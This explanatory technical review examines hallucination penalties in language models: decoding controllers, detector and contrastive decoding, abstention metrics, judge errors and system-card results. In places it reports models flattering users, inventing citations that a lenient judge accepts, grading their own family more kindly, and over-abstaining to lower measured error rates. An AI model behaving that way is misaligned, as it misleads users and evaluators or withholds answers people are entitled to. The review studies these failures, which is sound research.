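At step t, the controller receives a state s_t, such as the model's hidden state, and chooses an action a_t, such as a temperature of 0.7. The frozen model then draws a token at that setting. After the whole answer, a judge supplies a reward R = Q − λh, where Q is the task score and h is the hallucination label. If φ stands for the controller's weights and b for a baseline, the gradient of the expected reward is

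∇J(φ) = E[(R − b) Σ_t ∇log π_φ(a_t | s_t)]

This is the same policy gradient that trains a model's weights, but it has terms only for the controller's choices because, given those choices, the frozen model's token probabilities do not depend on φ.

Recent papers have built such controllers for other purposes. *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026) and *Test-Time Adaptive Decoding Policy via Learning for Self-Improving Generation* (Bhardwaj, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning and kept the language model frozen. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a temperature policy together with the model's weights. *The End of Manual Decoding* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) froze the model and trained the controller with cross-entropy. The last column of the table uses the best fixed setting as its baseline, excluding settings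 tuned on the test questions.

| | Controller sets | Trained for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Temperature | Correct mathematics | 72.1% → 82.3% of problems solved |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Temperature and top-p | Summary quality | Score on book chapters 0.212 → 0.277 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Temperature | Correct mathematics | 39.6% → 40.9%, average of six tests |
| Wang and colleagues | Temperature and top-p | Predicting correct mathematical solutions | 42.6% → 46.1%, average of four tests |

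None of the four measured hallucination or included it in the training objective. Su and colleagues also trained a controller that chooses one setting per prompt for programming problems. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on science questions, code and instruction following.

The largest gain also needs replication. Su and colleagues' controller chose among four temperatures using the model's hidden state and the number of tokens left. It solved 82.3% of problems on a single attempt, while a controller that received only the entropy of the next-token distribution solved 72.0%, so the hidden state seems to contain useful information. But in the paper's experiment with one setting per prompt, the best fixed setting reached only 77.1%, even with eight attempts per problem. Although the two experiments offered different settings, both sampled from a frozen model, and it would be surprising if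 temperature alone made such a difference.

The summarisation study is the most relevant to hallucination, because a summary can contradict its source. Its reward gives the most weight to overlap with a reference summary and adds terms for length, words shared with the source, repetition and final punctuation. A summary with a false date could score well on all of these. Bhardwaj and colleagues also measured their gains with the reward they trained on. On scientific articles, when they rewarded only overlap with the reference, the controller scored 0.169 and a fixed temperature scored 0.170. Much of the reported gain may therefore come from features such as length.

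Zhou and colleagues' temperature policy learned to use low temperatures for calculation, factual recall and final answers. This makes the model less likely to sample a wrong answer when the correct one is most probable, but it would also make a confident error more likely.

Wang and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning by making top-p differentiable. They sort the tokens by probability and multiply each probability by

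m = exp(−α · max(0, c − P))

where c is the running total of probability, P is the chosen threshold and α sets how sharply the weight falls beyond it. Cross-entropy can then train the controller directly. Where the model's favourite token was already correct, the loss pushed the temperature towards zero, as the derivative above predicts, so the researchers left many of these tokens out of training. Outside mathematics, the paper reports an average gain of 4.4 points for one model, but the four scores it lists imply about 1.6. A developer with token labels could add an unlikelihood loss to this method, though the controller would still be unable to reorder the tokens.

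### Weighting tokens by a detector

A detector can change the order. Let d_v be its estimate that the text is hallucinated once token v is added. The new probabilities are

p′(v) ∝ p(v) · (1 − d_v)^λ

If the detector gives "2002" a score of 0.8 and "2001" a score of 0.2, then at λ = 1 the products are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for "2002" and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for "2001", the right year. After rescaling, "2001" has a probability of 0.73. At λ = 0.25 its probability is only 0.49, so greedy decoding would still choose "2002". "2001" becomes the more likely token once λ exceeds about 0.29. HADEMIF, described earlier, corrects token probabilities in a similar way.

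Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, derive the formula at λ = 1 from Bayes' rule. The probability of a token, given that the text matches its source, is proportional to the model's probability for the token times the probability of a match once the token is added. They applied this to a small model that turns database entries into sentences, a closed-domain task. They trained their detector, which they call a critic, on the beginnings of correct descriptions and on corrupted versions. They trained one critic on texts whose last word had been replaced at random, and another also on texts with whole sentences replaced. For a third, they drew the wrong words from the generator's five most probable tokens.

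Annotators then examined descriptions of 100 inputs, all written with greedy decoding. The critics used λ = 0.25.

| | Major hallucination | Omission | Disfluent text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| Critic trained on replaced words | 30% | 20% | 17% |
| Critic trained on replaced sentences | 29% | 27% | 11% |
| Critic trained on the generator's likely words | 37% | 26% | 21% |

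An automatic entailment test on the full test set supports the result. The critic trained on replaced sentences raised the share of faithful outputs from 84.1% to 86.8%. The last critic may have done worse because the training data marked some of the generator's likely words as wrong when they were acceptable. The fluency figures are weak evidence because annotators agreed on disfluency barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.07, compared with 0.68 for major hallucinations).

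The critic examined only the five most probable tokens at each step, so it could not promote a correct word outside that group. It was also unreliable on the first few words, and the researchers increased λ gradually over the first five tokens. A detector for decoding has to recognise an error as the model writes it, which is hard for a network trained to predict the final outcome. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* examined the value network from PPO, which estimates the final reward from a partial answer. Its estimate fell at a later contradiction but not at the mistake that caused it.

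#### Choosing among sentences

Scoring whole sentences gives the detector more text to judge. Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, did this for image captions, where a hallucination is an object that the image does not contain. The model writes up to 30 candidates for the next sentence, and a program keeps the one with the highest value of

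w · r_hal + (1 − w) · r_rec

Here r_hal is a detector's score for how well the caption avoids hallucinated objects, and r_rec estimates the share of the image's objects that the caption mentions. A developer can change w for each request without retraining. The table shows results for the model LLaVA-1.5 7B on the COCO image set.

| Decoding | Mentioned objects that are hallucinated | Real objects mentioned |
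|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 15.1% | 81.3% |
| w = 1 | 4.5% | 76.0% |
| w = 0.5 | 5.3% | 78.6% |
| w = 0.25 | 7.7% | 81.6% |
| w = 0 | 24.2% | 85.2% |

At w = 0.25, hallucination fell by about half with no loss of real objects. Choosing after every sentence was also more efficient than best-of-n selection on complete captions, since picking from five candidates per sentence gave less hallucination than picking from 30 whole captions. The benefit was smaller on Llama 3.2 Vision, which hallucinated less to begin with. Its rate fell from 5.8% to 4.4% at w = 1.

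Other methods differ mainly in where the score comes from. *HaloProbe* (2026) also scores partial captions and uses a weight to trade hallucination against coverage. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) trains a small reward model to reproduce the captioning model's own ability to recognise hallucinations. *Monitoring Decoding* (2025) compares token probabilities with those of a reference model and resamples only the suspicious tokens. *Token-Guard* (2026) combines a token's probability with its similarity to the hidden states of the preceding text, so a confident error that fits its context could still score well.

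### Regularized Contrastive Decoding

A developer can also train a second model to hallucinate and steer away from its preferences. Sheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Contrastive Decoding with Hard Negative Samples for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on hallucinated answers with ordinary cross-entropy. They also trained it on versions of the same examples with slightly altered input embeddings, chosen to make the hallucinated answer harder to predict. This should teach the weaker model a wider range of errors. During decoding, each token gets the score

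F(v) = log p(v) − λ · log q(v)

where p comes from the original model and q from the weaker one. A softmax turns the scores back into probabilities. A filter first removes any token whose original probability is less than a fraction γ of the highest one.

The method needs labelled hallucinations for training but no detector during decoding. Its λ has a different effect from a detector's weight, as these invented examples show for λ = 1.6, the value the researchers preferred on TruthfulQA:

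| Original model, right token | Weaker model, right token | Right token after contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

Each example has one right token and one wrong one. The contrast corrects the error in the top row. In the bottom row it nearly halves the probability of a correct answer, even though the weaker model is more likely to err than the original. This happens because a λ above 1 penalises any token to which both models assign a very high probability. If γ were above 0.11, the filter would prevent the damage by removing the wrong token. Sheng and colleagues found that λ values above 1.6 began to lower the share of questions on which the model preferred the correct answer, which they attribute to excessive penalties on correct tokens.

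The next table compares the method with ordinary decoding and with an earlier contrastive method that trains the weaker model without altered embeddings. All figures are accuracies for Llama 2 7B Chat.

| Test | Greedy | Contrast without altered embeddings | Regularized Contrastive Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, best answer preferred | 37.6% | 46.3% | 50.1% |
| FACTOR, expert questions | 66.1% | 68.6% | 78.8% |
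| FACTOR, news | 65.1% | 65.1% | 65.4% |
| TriviaQA | 46.5% | 50.9% | 51.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 23.5% | 26.2% | 26.6% |

Contrast clearly helps on several tests, but the altered embeddings added only about 0.3 points on the two question-answering sets. The researchers picked the best training data and strength of alteration separately for each benchmark, which favours their method. The large gain on expert questions comes from a 236-item test and appeared when the weaker model learned from question-answering data. Training it on summaries gave 66.1%, no better than greedy decoding.

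TruthfulQA and FACTOR, as used here, compare the probabilities of given texts. In a separate test with written answers, Sheng and colleagues rated 68.1% of responses truthful, compared with 62.9% for the earlier contrastive method, but they did not test greedy decoding. The experiments therefore do not show how much the method lowers the hallucination rate of ordinary written answers.

*Beyond Tokens* (2026) surveys decoding methods, including *DeCoRe*, which contrasts the original model with a masked copy instead of training a second model. *DeCoRe* adjusts the contrast according to the model's uncertainty.

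### Cost and fluency

Changing a model's weights usually leaves the cost of each token the same. Decoding methods add work to every answer:

| Method | Time relative to greedy or ordinary decoding |
|---|---|
| Temperature and top-p controller (Wang and colleagues) | 1.01 to 1.02 times |
| Regularized Contrastive Decoding (Sheng and colleagues) | 2.8 times |
| Choosing among 10 candidate sentences (Mañas and colleagues) | 5 times |
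| Choosing among 30 candidate sentences (Mañas and colleagues) | 11 times |

The figures come from different models and machines. The contrastive method should add relatively less overhead to a large model, because the weaker model can stay small. Contrasting Llama 2 70B with a 7B model raised the larger model's TruthfulQA score from 37.7% to 54.7%. Lango and Dušek report that their critic slows decoding but give no timings.

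In return, the developer can turn the penalty off or change its weight for each request, and the original model stays intact. Sheng and colleagues found no loss on the general benchmarks MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but they did not measure fluency. Weighting individual tokens can hurt fluency, since the detector may give a high score to a word that makes the sentence hard to finish. Choosing among complete sentences reduces that risk, because the frozen model generated each candidate in full. Unlikelihood training on contradictions hardly raised perplexity on ordinary dialogue, so changing the model's weights need not harm fluency much either.

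## How is the cost to helpfulness measured, and how strong should the penalty be?

A model can lower its hallucination rate by learning more or by answering fewer questions. AA-Omniscience, a factual test on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* leaderboard, defines the rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. In one version of the leaderboard, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate (1%), so it must have declined nearly every question it could not answer. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers (67%) but was not among the three models with the lowest rates.

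### Measures of helpfulness

In an invented example, two models get the same 1,000 questions. Model A answers 810 correctly and 90 incorrectly, and abstains on 100. Model B answers 180 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and abstains on 800.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, share of attempted answers | 10% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate, share of all questions | 9% | 2% |
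| Hallucination rate, share of questions not answered correctly | 47% | 2% |
| Coverage (share of questions attempted) | 90% | 20% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 90% | 90% |
| Correct answers, share of all questions | 81% | 18% |
| Accuracy when forced to answer | 82% | 81% |

The models have equal hallucination rates per attempted answer, and B does better on the other two rates, although it gives fewer than a quarter as many correct answers as the other model. The last row shows what happens when a developer repeats the test without allowing abstention. B then gets 810 questions right, 630 more than before, and a weaker penalty could recover many of those answers. If B's forced accuracy were only 25%, most of its abstentions would be justified, and it would need more knowledge or a search tool instead of a weaker penalty.

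These categories miss vague answers. Kalai and colleagues contrast the answer "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn". A model that switches to vague answers keeps its coverage and becomes more accurate, but its answers are less useful.

For long answers, developers can count correct claims. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* does this for two GPT-5 models and two older ones:

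| | Claims that are false | Responses with a major false claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

If the first column pools the claims from all responses, gpt-5-main made about 0.4 fewer false claims per response than GPT-4o and 0.9 fewer correct ones. The tradeoff was better for gpt-5-thinking, which made about 0.8 fewer false claims per response than o3 and 0.5 fewer correct ones. The counts do not show whether the missing claims were useful or padding.

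Judged preference, the basis of the win rates in earlier experiments, can help with that, but judges often favour long answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) corrects for length on HealthBench, a test in which a judge scores medical answers against a list of criteria. It deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. This discourages padding, but a model that leaves out a necessary warning also gains from it.

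Shorter answers are not necessarily more accurate. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes an October update that OpenAI intended to make GPT-6 Luna, the model in ChatGPT's free version, briefer and less flattering. Responses in OpenAI's health tests became about 12% shorter, but the error rate rose on all six of its factual measures, and the length-adjusted HealthBench score fell from 50.4 to 48.2.

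Preference scores can also penalize abstention. Kalai and colleagues note that WildBench's scoring guide may rank "I don't know" below a "fair" answer that contains a hallucination. The win rates in the penalty experiments described so far came mostly from model judges, so they do not show how users would rate an abstention. User ratings can mislead too. Infobae reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because the model had become too flattering, which OpenAI attributed to giving too much weight to immediate feedback such as thumbs-up ratings. To find out whether abstention helps users, a developer would have to ask them after they have learned which answers were false.

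### Choosing λ by a sweep

The most direct way to choose λ is a sweep, which means training the same model with several values and measuring each result. The table shows an ideal sweep for an invented model whose chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. The model's confidence on each question equals that chance, and it answers only when the chance is above λ/(1 + λ). All shares are out of all questions.

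| λ | Threshold | Coverage | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 25% | 21.9% | 3.1% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 10% | 9.5% | 0.5% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 loses one correct answer for every three errors avoided, while raising it from 3 to 9 loses nearly five correct answers for every error avoided.

The best row depends on how much harm an error does. A wrong drug dose can do far more damage than the wrong year for a film, so a medical service might choose λ = 9 and a quiz app λ = 0. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to real harms, because those differ by problem, application and user group. They add that without a stated threshold, no single model will be best in general unless it is always correct. A developer who releases one model to everyone therefore has to either accept a λ that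 is too high for some users and too low for others, or train the model to follow a threshold given in the prompt.

In a real sweep, the value of λ in the code may not be the effective penalty for an error, because GRPO can cancel it and F-DPO uses it as a target gap. Developers should therefore compare the trained models by their measured coverage and error rates. They should also repeat each run, because scores can vary by chance, as PRISM's seemed to. The baseline should be the same training without a penalty, since comparing with the untrained model can hide a loss of accuracy, as it did for TruthRL.

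### Setting a maximum hallucination rate

Instead of setting a price, a developer can set a maximum hallucination rate ε and minimise the task loss subject to

E[h] ≤ ε

The training program then adjusts λ after each step:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured rate − ε))

Here η sets how fast λ changes. If ε is 5%, η is 0.5 and the measured rate is 20%, λ increases by 0.075. It keeps rising while the rate is above 5% and falls once the rate drops below that. If training settles, either the rate equals ε or λ is zero because the model meets the limit without a penalty. For the invented model in the sweep, limiting errors to 5% of all questions leads to a λ of about 2.2. The model then attempts 32% of all questions and gets 27% of the total right.

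Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026) used this kind of update to train a detector in *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection*. Their constraints required the detector to give a claim and its paraphrase the same verdict and to judge the paraphrase correctly. The detector's F1 score, which falls with both missed errors and false alarms, averaged 79.7 across eleven datasets, compared with 77.3 when λ stayed fixed. However, they set every tolerance ε to zero, and the constrained quantities cannot be negative, so λ could rise but never fall. The experiment therefore supports a penalty that grows during training, but it did not test whether λ settles at a useful level under a realistic limit. If a hallucination constraint also used ε = 0, λ would rise after every measured error.

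#### When abstaining is the cheapest way to comply

A model that always abstains satisfies the constraint for any ε, and only the task loss discourages this. If the task loss treats an abstention as no worse than a correct answer, or if the model can learn to abstain much faster than it can learn to search or recall a fact, training will probably satisfy the constraint through abstention. Limiting the hallucination rate per attempted answer does not solve the problem, because the model can still meet that limit by answering only the questions that are easiest for it.

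The update can also react too slowly to stop a collapse. Suppose the rate starts at 50% and ε is 5%, so λ rises by 0.45η per step. If the model then stops answering, the measured rate is zero and λ falls by only 0.05η per step, so it takes nine of these steps to undo one earlier increase. Even when λ returns to zero, the model may write too few answers for the task reward to reinforce them, as in the collapses that Che and colleagues studied.

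A second constraint can require a minimum coverage κ, with its own weight μ:

μ ← max(0, μ + η(κ − measured coverage))

The two limits may be incompatible. The invented model cannot attempt 60% of the questions without getting at least 18% of all questions wrong. If a developer demands 60% coverage and at most 5% errors, λ and μ will both keep growing. The developer then has to relax a limit or improve the model's knowledge, for instance by adding search.

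### What judge errors cost

The calculations so far assume a perfect judge. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them hallucinated, and an imperfect judge detects 90% of the hallucinations but wrongly flags 10% of the correct answers.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Suppose a judge correctly classifies 90% of hallucinated answers and 90% of correct ones, and each answer it flags as hallucinated is penalized. If 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, the judge flags 90 of them and 90 correct ones, so half of the penalties fall on correct answers. This share grows as the model improves. If only 20 of the 1,000 are hallucinated, the judge flags 18 of them and 98 correct ones, and the share rises to 84%.

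Random false alarms do little to distort the model's choice between answers. The judge flags an answer with probability 0.1 + 0.8h, where h is the probability that the answer contains a hallucination. The constant 0.1 has no effect on the average gradient, just as a baseline has none. The training signal against hallucinations is noisier and a fifth weaker, but on average it points in the same direction. However, if the model can abstain and the judge never flags abstentions, false alarms encourage the model to abstain, because each answer carries a 10% risk of a false alarm and an abstention carries none.

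The effect is worse under a constraint. If the true hallucination rate is H and the model answers everything, the measured rate is 0.1 + 0.8H, which never drops below 10%. With ε = 5%, λ would keep rising until the model abstained on at least half of its questions, even if every answer it gave was correct. A developer who knows the judge's error rates can avoid this by using the corrected rate

H = (measured rate − 0.1)/0.8

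in the update. (For a model that sometimes abstains, this gives the rate per attempted answer if the measured rate also counts only attempts.) The correction repairs the value of λ, but the judge still penalises the wrong answers.

#### Which true statements suffer

False alarms are unlikely to be random. In the example, suppose 700 of the 900 correct answers are about well-known subjects and 200 are about obscure ones. The judge could flag 3% of the first group (21 answers) and 34.5% of the second (69 answers), which still gives 90 false alarms. Obscure subjects would then account for 22% of correct answers but 77% of false alarms.

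If a judge wrongly rejects a fraction m of correct answers of some kind (its false-alarm rate), the earlier formula implies that even a model that is always right should give such answers only if λ is less than (1 − m)/m. This limit is about 32 for the well-known subjects and 1.9 for the obscure ones, so at λ = 3 the model would do best to abstain on the obscure subjects. A strict penalty therefore needs a more accurate judge than a mild one.

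The statements most at risk are those the judge cannot check or recognise, such as the court opinions in Naboulsi's study or correct answers phrased in unexpected ways. Stored evidence may also not cover recent events.

Detector accuracy also varies with the material. Lin and colleagues' best detector had an F1 score of 89.5 on a dataset of long answers but 61.5 on a fact-checking dataset. A developer whose users ask fact-checking questions would miss this weakness by looking only at the average over the eleven datasets. Developers should measure the false-alarm rate separately for each subject, language and style of answer that they expect.

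#### Similar judges in training and testing

Testing with the judge used in training, or with a close relative, hides these problems. If both judges mark true statements about obscure people as false, a model that stops making such statements will seem to hallucinate less. A model that learns to invent citations will also seem to improve if both judges accept them. For example, Mask-DPO's gain was much larger when measured by the judge that chose its training pairs than by FActScore.

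A judge's scores may also depend on who it is told wrote a text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts of unacceptable behaviour. It scored the same transcript 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude had produced it. The difference is small and the test did not involve factual answers, but the result is a reason for caution when a model grades its own family.

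People can check a random sample of answers, but the sample needs to include answers that the judge passed. In the example above, only 10 of the 820 passed answers are hallucinated, so a sample of 100 of them would contain about one. Estimating the detection rate accurately would take a much larger sample, or one with more of the doubtful cases.

### Results for deployed models

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on safety tests, with each major model. The cards from September 2026 no longer cover the newest models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists later releases, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

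OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The card's section on hallucinations does not give coverage or the number of correct claims, so Astra may have improved partly by leaving things out. The choice of conversations may also favour Astra, because if some of the flagged errors came from Sol, OpenAI selected cases where Sol had already failed.

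Anthropic counts correct, wrong and declined answers separately. It ran Mythos 5.1 on the public part of AA-Omniscience without web search and subtracted the share of wrong answers from the share of correct ones. The net score of 0.57 was slightly lower than the older Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 abstained less and gave both more correct answers and more wrong ones. Since the net score hardly changed, the two increases must have been about equal. Mythos 5.1 would therefore be better for a user with λ below 1, while Mythos 5 would be better for one with λ well above 1.

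Other Claude results are also mixed. Anthropic found a "surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model was wrong on 12.1% of questions in a multilingual test, the lowest rate in the comparison, and replied "unsure" on 55.2%. If it answered the rest correctly, about 27% of its attempts were wrong.

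#### An independent test

Artificial Analysis also ranks models by net score on AA-Omniscience, which runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer loses one point and an abstention scores zero, so λ is 1. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on accuracy and net score, but 15th on avoiding wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly.

Newer results show a similar split. Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Artificial Analysis gives it a hallucination rate of 11%, again as a share of the questions it did not answer correctly. These figures imply that Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Since its net score was no higher than Carbon's, it must have answered at least 14%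 wrongly.

The ranking therefore depends on λ. At λ = 0, Fable 5.1 leads by 9 points. At λ = 9, Carbon scores about 18 and Fable 5.1 scores −58 or less. The benchmark uses λ = 1, which suits a user for whom one error cancels out one correct answer but is too lenient for many medical or legal uses.

#### Did a training penalty cause the changes?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic credits a hallucination penalty in the section on factual errors in its September card. OpenAI says its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, but does not say the same about the fall in hallucinations. Anthropic links the change in Mythos 5.1's score to less frequent abstention, but does not explain why the model abstains less. More knowledge, longer reasoning or a different mix of training examples could produce the same results as a penalty. To separate these causes, a developer would have to train the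 same model with and without the penalty and publish both results.
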